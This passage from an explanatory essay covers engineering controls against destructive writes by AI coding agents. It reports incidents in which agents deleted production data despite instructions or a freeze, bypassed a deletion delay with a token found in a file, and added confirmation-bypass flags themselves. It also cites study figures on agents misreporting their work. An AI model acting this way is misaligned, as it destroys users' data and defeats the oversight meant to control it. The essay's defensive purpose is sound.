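A revision check could still have helped by accident. The PocketOS agent hadn't looked into the volume before deleting it, according to its own explanation. An applier that requires a revision would have refused the call and made the agent read the volume's record first. If the record was marked "production", the agent might have noticed, but if it didn't, its second attempt would have passed.

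### Permissions and conditions the model cannot change

A token that worked only in staging would have stopped the PocketOS deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning. An agent's permissions can also be narrower than those of the person it works for. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) introduces such a limit for the company's data platform. An administrator sets maximum permissions that apply only while an agent is active, and the agent can do only what both this limit and the user's own roles allow. The limit therefore depends on Snowflake detecting that an agent is active.

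Not every service offers permissions this fine-grained. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* (dimau), a Railway customer asked for a read-only token. The accepted answer was that none exists and that he should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. The PocketOS agent had similar instructions and broke them.

Where permissions are too coarse, the applier can test a condition. It has to look up the environment itself. If the tool had asked the PocketOS agent to fill in a field called `environment`, the agent would presumably have written "staging" in good faith. A hosting company's applier might run this statement:

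```sql
UPDATE volumes
SET delete_after = clock_timestamp() + interval '48 hours',
    revision = revision + 1
WHERE id = '3d2c42fb'
  AND revision = 17
  AND environment = 'staging'
  AND delete_after IS NULL;
```

The model supplies only the volume's number. The runtime adds the revision, the tool's developer wrote the conditions, and only administrators can edit the `environment` column. For a production volume, the statement changes nothing and the applier rejects the proposal, while a staging volume is only scheduled for deletion.

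Prisma 8, the latest version of Prisma, has a related check. Each database stores a marker that identifies the current version of its structure, and each migration (a file of commands that changes the structure) specifies the version it starts from. If the marker doesn't match that version, Prisma does not run the migration. Madden lists a wrong connection string among the mistakes this stops, but it does so only if the two databases have different structures. A test database often has exactly the same structure as the production one, so their markers match. To prevent the mistake in that case, each database would also need its own identifier, and the migration would have to specify which one it is for.

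The same version removes the shadow database, since Prisma now compares the two structures without connecting to any database. This is a better fix for the July accident than any condition, because the field where an agent could put the wrong address no longer exists.

### Previews tied to the exact change

A preview might have distinguished the Railway customer's two volumes if it had shown which of them contained data. No general rule would have distinguished them, because both belonged to the same production service.

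The applier should produce the preview from the stored records, because a description written by the model would repeat the model's mistake. If the model has mistaken a production volume for an unused staging one, its description would read "delete unused staging volume", while the applier's might read "delete the production database's volume, 40 GB, last written 3 seconds ago". The reviewer approves a fingerprint of that exact change and the revision. The applier compares both again before it acts, because an approval can go stale while it waits.

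Prisma 8 ties consent to specific changes in this way. In an unattended run, its `db update` command stops before destroying data and lists every operation that would do so. The flag `-y` then accepts only the operations in the current plan, whereas an older flag, `--accept-data-loss`, accepted any loss the command caused. However, the agent can add `-y` itself. According to Madden, the old error messages included the flag that would bypass them, and agents used it. In one case, he writes, a request for a single new field ended with 87 dropped tables. Crane therefore demands a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent to a person by text message or email.

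Railway's built-in agent stages its changes until the user deploys them. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (May 2026), danniel-porto believed that it had erased his database. Railway's automated reply pointed out that his screenshots showed both volume changes as "Discarded", which meant that Railway had never applied them. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, by another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports that the same agent deleted his data while looking into a connection error. Nobody from Railway answered in that thread, so it isn't clear whether the staging failed, he approved the deletion without noticing it, or the data was still there.

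### Delayed deletion

A delay is useful even when every earlier check has missed the mistake. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how Railway's works:

1. The server checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor login, asks for the second factor.
2. It marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators.
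3. It waits for someone to cancel. If anyone does, it restores the volume.
4. After 48 hours without a cancellation, it deletes the volume permanently.

In the code he prints, the function deleted immediately if the caller didn't ask for a delay, or if the request lacked a user or a change number. A function that fails closed would delay every deletion unless an authorised person had asked for an immediate one. The agent must not be able to skip the delay.

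The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company that first looked on Monday morning would have been too late. The final deletion is also a write that has waited two days, so the program should check once more that nobody has resumed using the volume.

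A delay covers only the operations its developers thought of as deletion. According to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, Railway's 48-hour delay applies when a customer deletes a volume but not when they wipe it. The Prisma accident removed a database's tables but not the database itself, so a delay on deleting databases wouldn't have started. For changes inside a database, the applier can copy the old rows to a history table in the same transaction that changes them, so that both deletions and wrong overwrites can be reversed. Nothing similar works for a payment or an email, so the delay has to come before it is sent.

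### Backups outside the agent's reach

Backups give little protection if the agent can delete them. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the data separately. At DataTalksClub, an online course platform, Claude Code ran a Terraform command that deleted two and a half years of student submissions along with the automatic snapshots, according to the owner's post quoted in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*.

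Backups should therefore be in a separate account that neither the agent nor the applier can log in to. The program that makes the backups needs permission to add new copies but not to delete old ones. Someone also has to practise restoring them, because a failed backup can go unnoticed until someone needs it, as Mastiff's apparently did.

The age of the latest usable backup determines how much a company loses. While PocketOS was running on its three-month-old backup, Crane spent a day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

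Restoring an old copy also weakens the other controls. The restored database lacks every idempotency key and proposal status recorded since the backup, so it would treat a late retry from that period as a new request. The shop should keep its applier and outbox stopped until staff have compared the restored data with the payment company's records.

### Ways around the applier

All these controls depend on the agent having no other way to reach the data. Railway's 48-hour delay didn't apply when the PocketOS agent used a token from a file and an ordinary command for sending web requests. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which keeps no tokens on disk and offers a fixed set of tools, and he claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" there. But an agent that also has a shell can still find an old token and send the same web request.

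Tokens in files are not the only such route. A developer's computer is often already logged in to the cloud provider's command-line tool. Deployment systems run committed code under their own powerful login, so an agent that is allowed to commit code can act through them. A runtime that sends only writes to the applier can also misclassify a command. For example, `prisma migrate diff` sounds like a read, but it emptied a database when one address was wrong.

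A list of forbidden commands helps only partly. tianpan.co advises developers to deny their agents `git restore` and similar commands, which should prevent the most common accidents, but an agent that can write and run a script can get the same result another way. It is safer to run the agent in a container or on a separate machine that holds no login except the one for submitting proposals, and to block network access to everything it doesn't need. A developer can test this by trying every route to delete a dummy record from inside the agent's environment, all of which should fail except submitting a proposal.

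Madden accepts that no tool can restrain a program that has the database's password. Prisma plans to offer a Migration Runner, which would work much like an applier, for databases it hosts. The agent would request a migration, and the Runner would take a backup before carrying it out. The Runner could also try the migration on a copy first. The agent would need only a token for Prisma's interface. But the PocketOS loss began with a token for a hosting company's interface, so the protection depends on what else the Prisma token allows.

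Separating the agent from the data also makes a freeze enforceable. Fortune (2025) reports, based on a user's posts, that in July 2025 the coding platform Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user had declared a "code and action freeze". That freeze was evidently only an instruction. An operator can freeze the data by stopping the applier. Proposals then wait in the queue and either expire or go through the usual checks once the applier restarts.

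### How common stale and duplicate writes are

No study cited here measures what share of agents' errors are stale or duplicate writes. The largest collection of real failures comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, who examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents in 1,639 code repositories. They had GPT-5.4 search each session for points where the developer objected to what the agent had done, then check its own findings against the evidence. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. An episode can belong to more than one category:

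| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misread the code or the state of the system | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| It sent malformed commands | 2.9% |

A stale write could fall under misreading the system or faulty code, but a duplicate doesn't clearly fit any category. The PocketOS deletion would count as both breaking an instruction and doing more than the developer had asked. Breaking an instruction accounted for 49% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32% in code editors.

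Tang and colleagues count only errors that the developer objected to in the chat, so even a separate category would have missed many cases. Li's agents usually reported the task as completed after duplicating a write, which gives a user little reason to object. Coding sessions also involve few payments or shared customer records, so their error rates may be a poor guide to those in customer service.

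Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of episodes made extra work for developers and reduced their trust but caused no irreversible damage. That figure is rough, since the model's severity labels matched the human experts' labels in only 64% of the cases the experts checked. News reports have the opposite bias, towards severe damage, because a deleted company database makes headlines while a shop may not even notice a second $80 credit.

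A team with an applier can measure its own error rates from the queue, which records every refused revision, failed condition and repeated key. Staff would still have to review a sample, because some refused writes would have been safe and some keys repeat only because the runtime lost a reply and resent the request.
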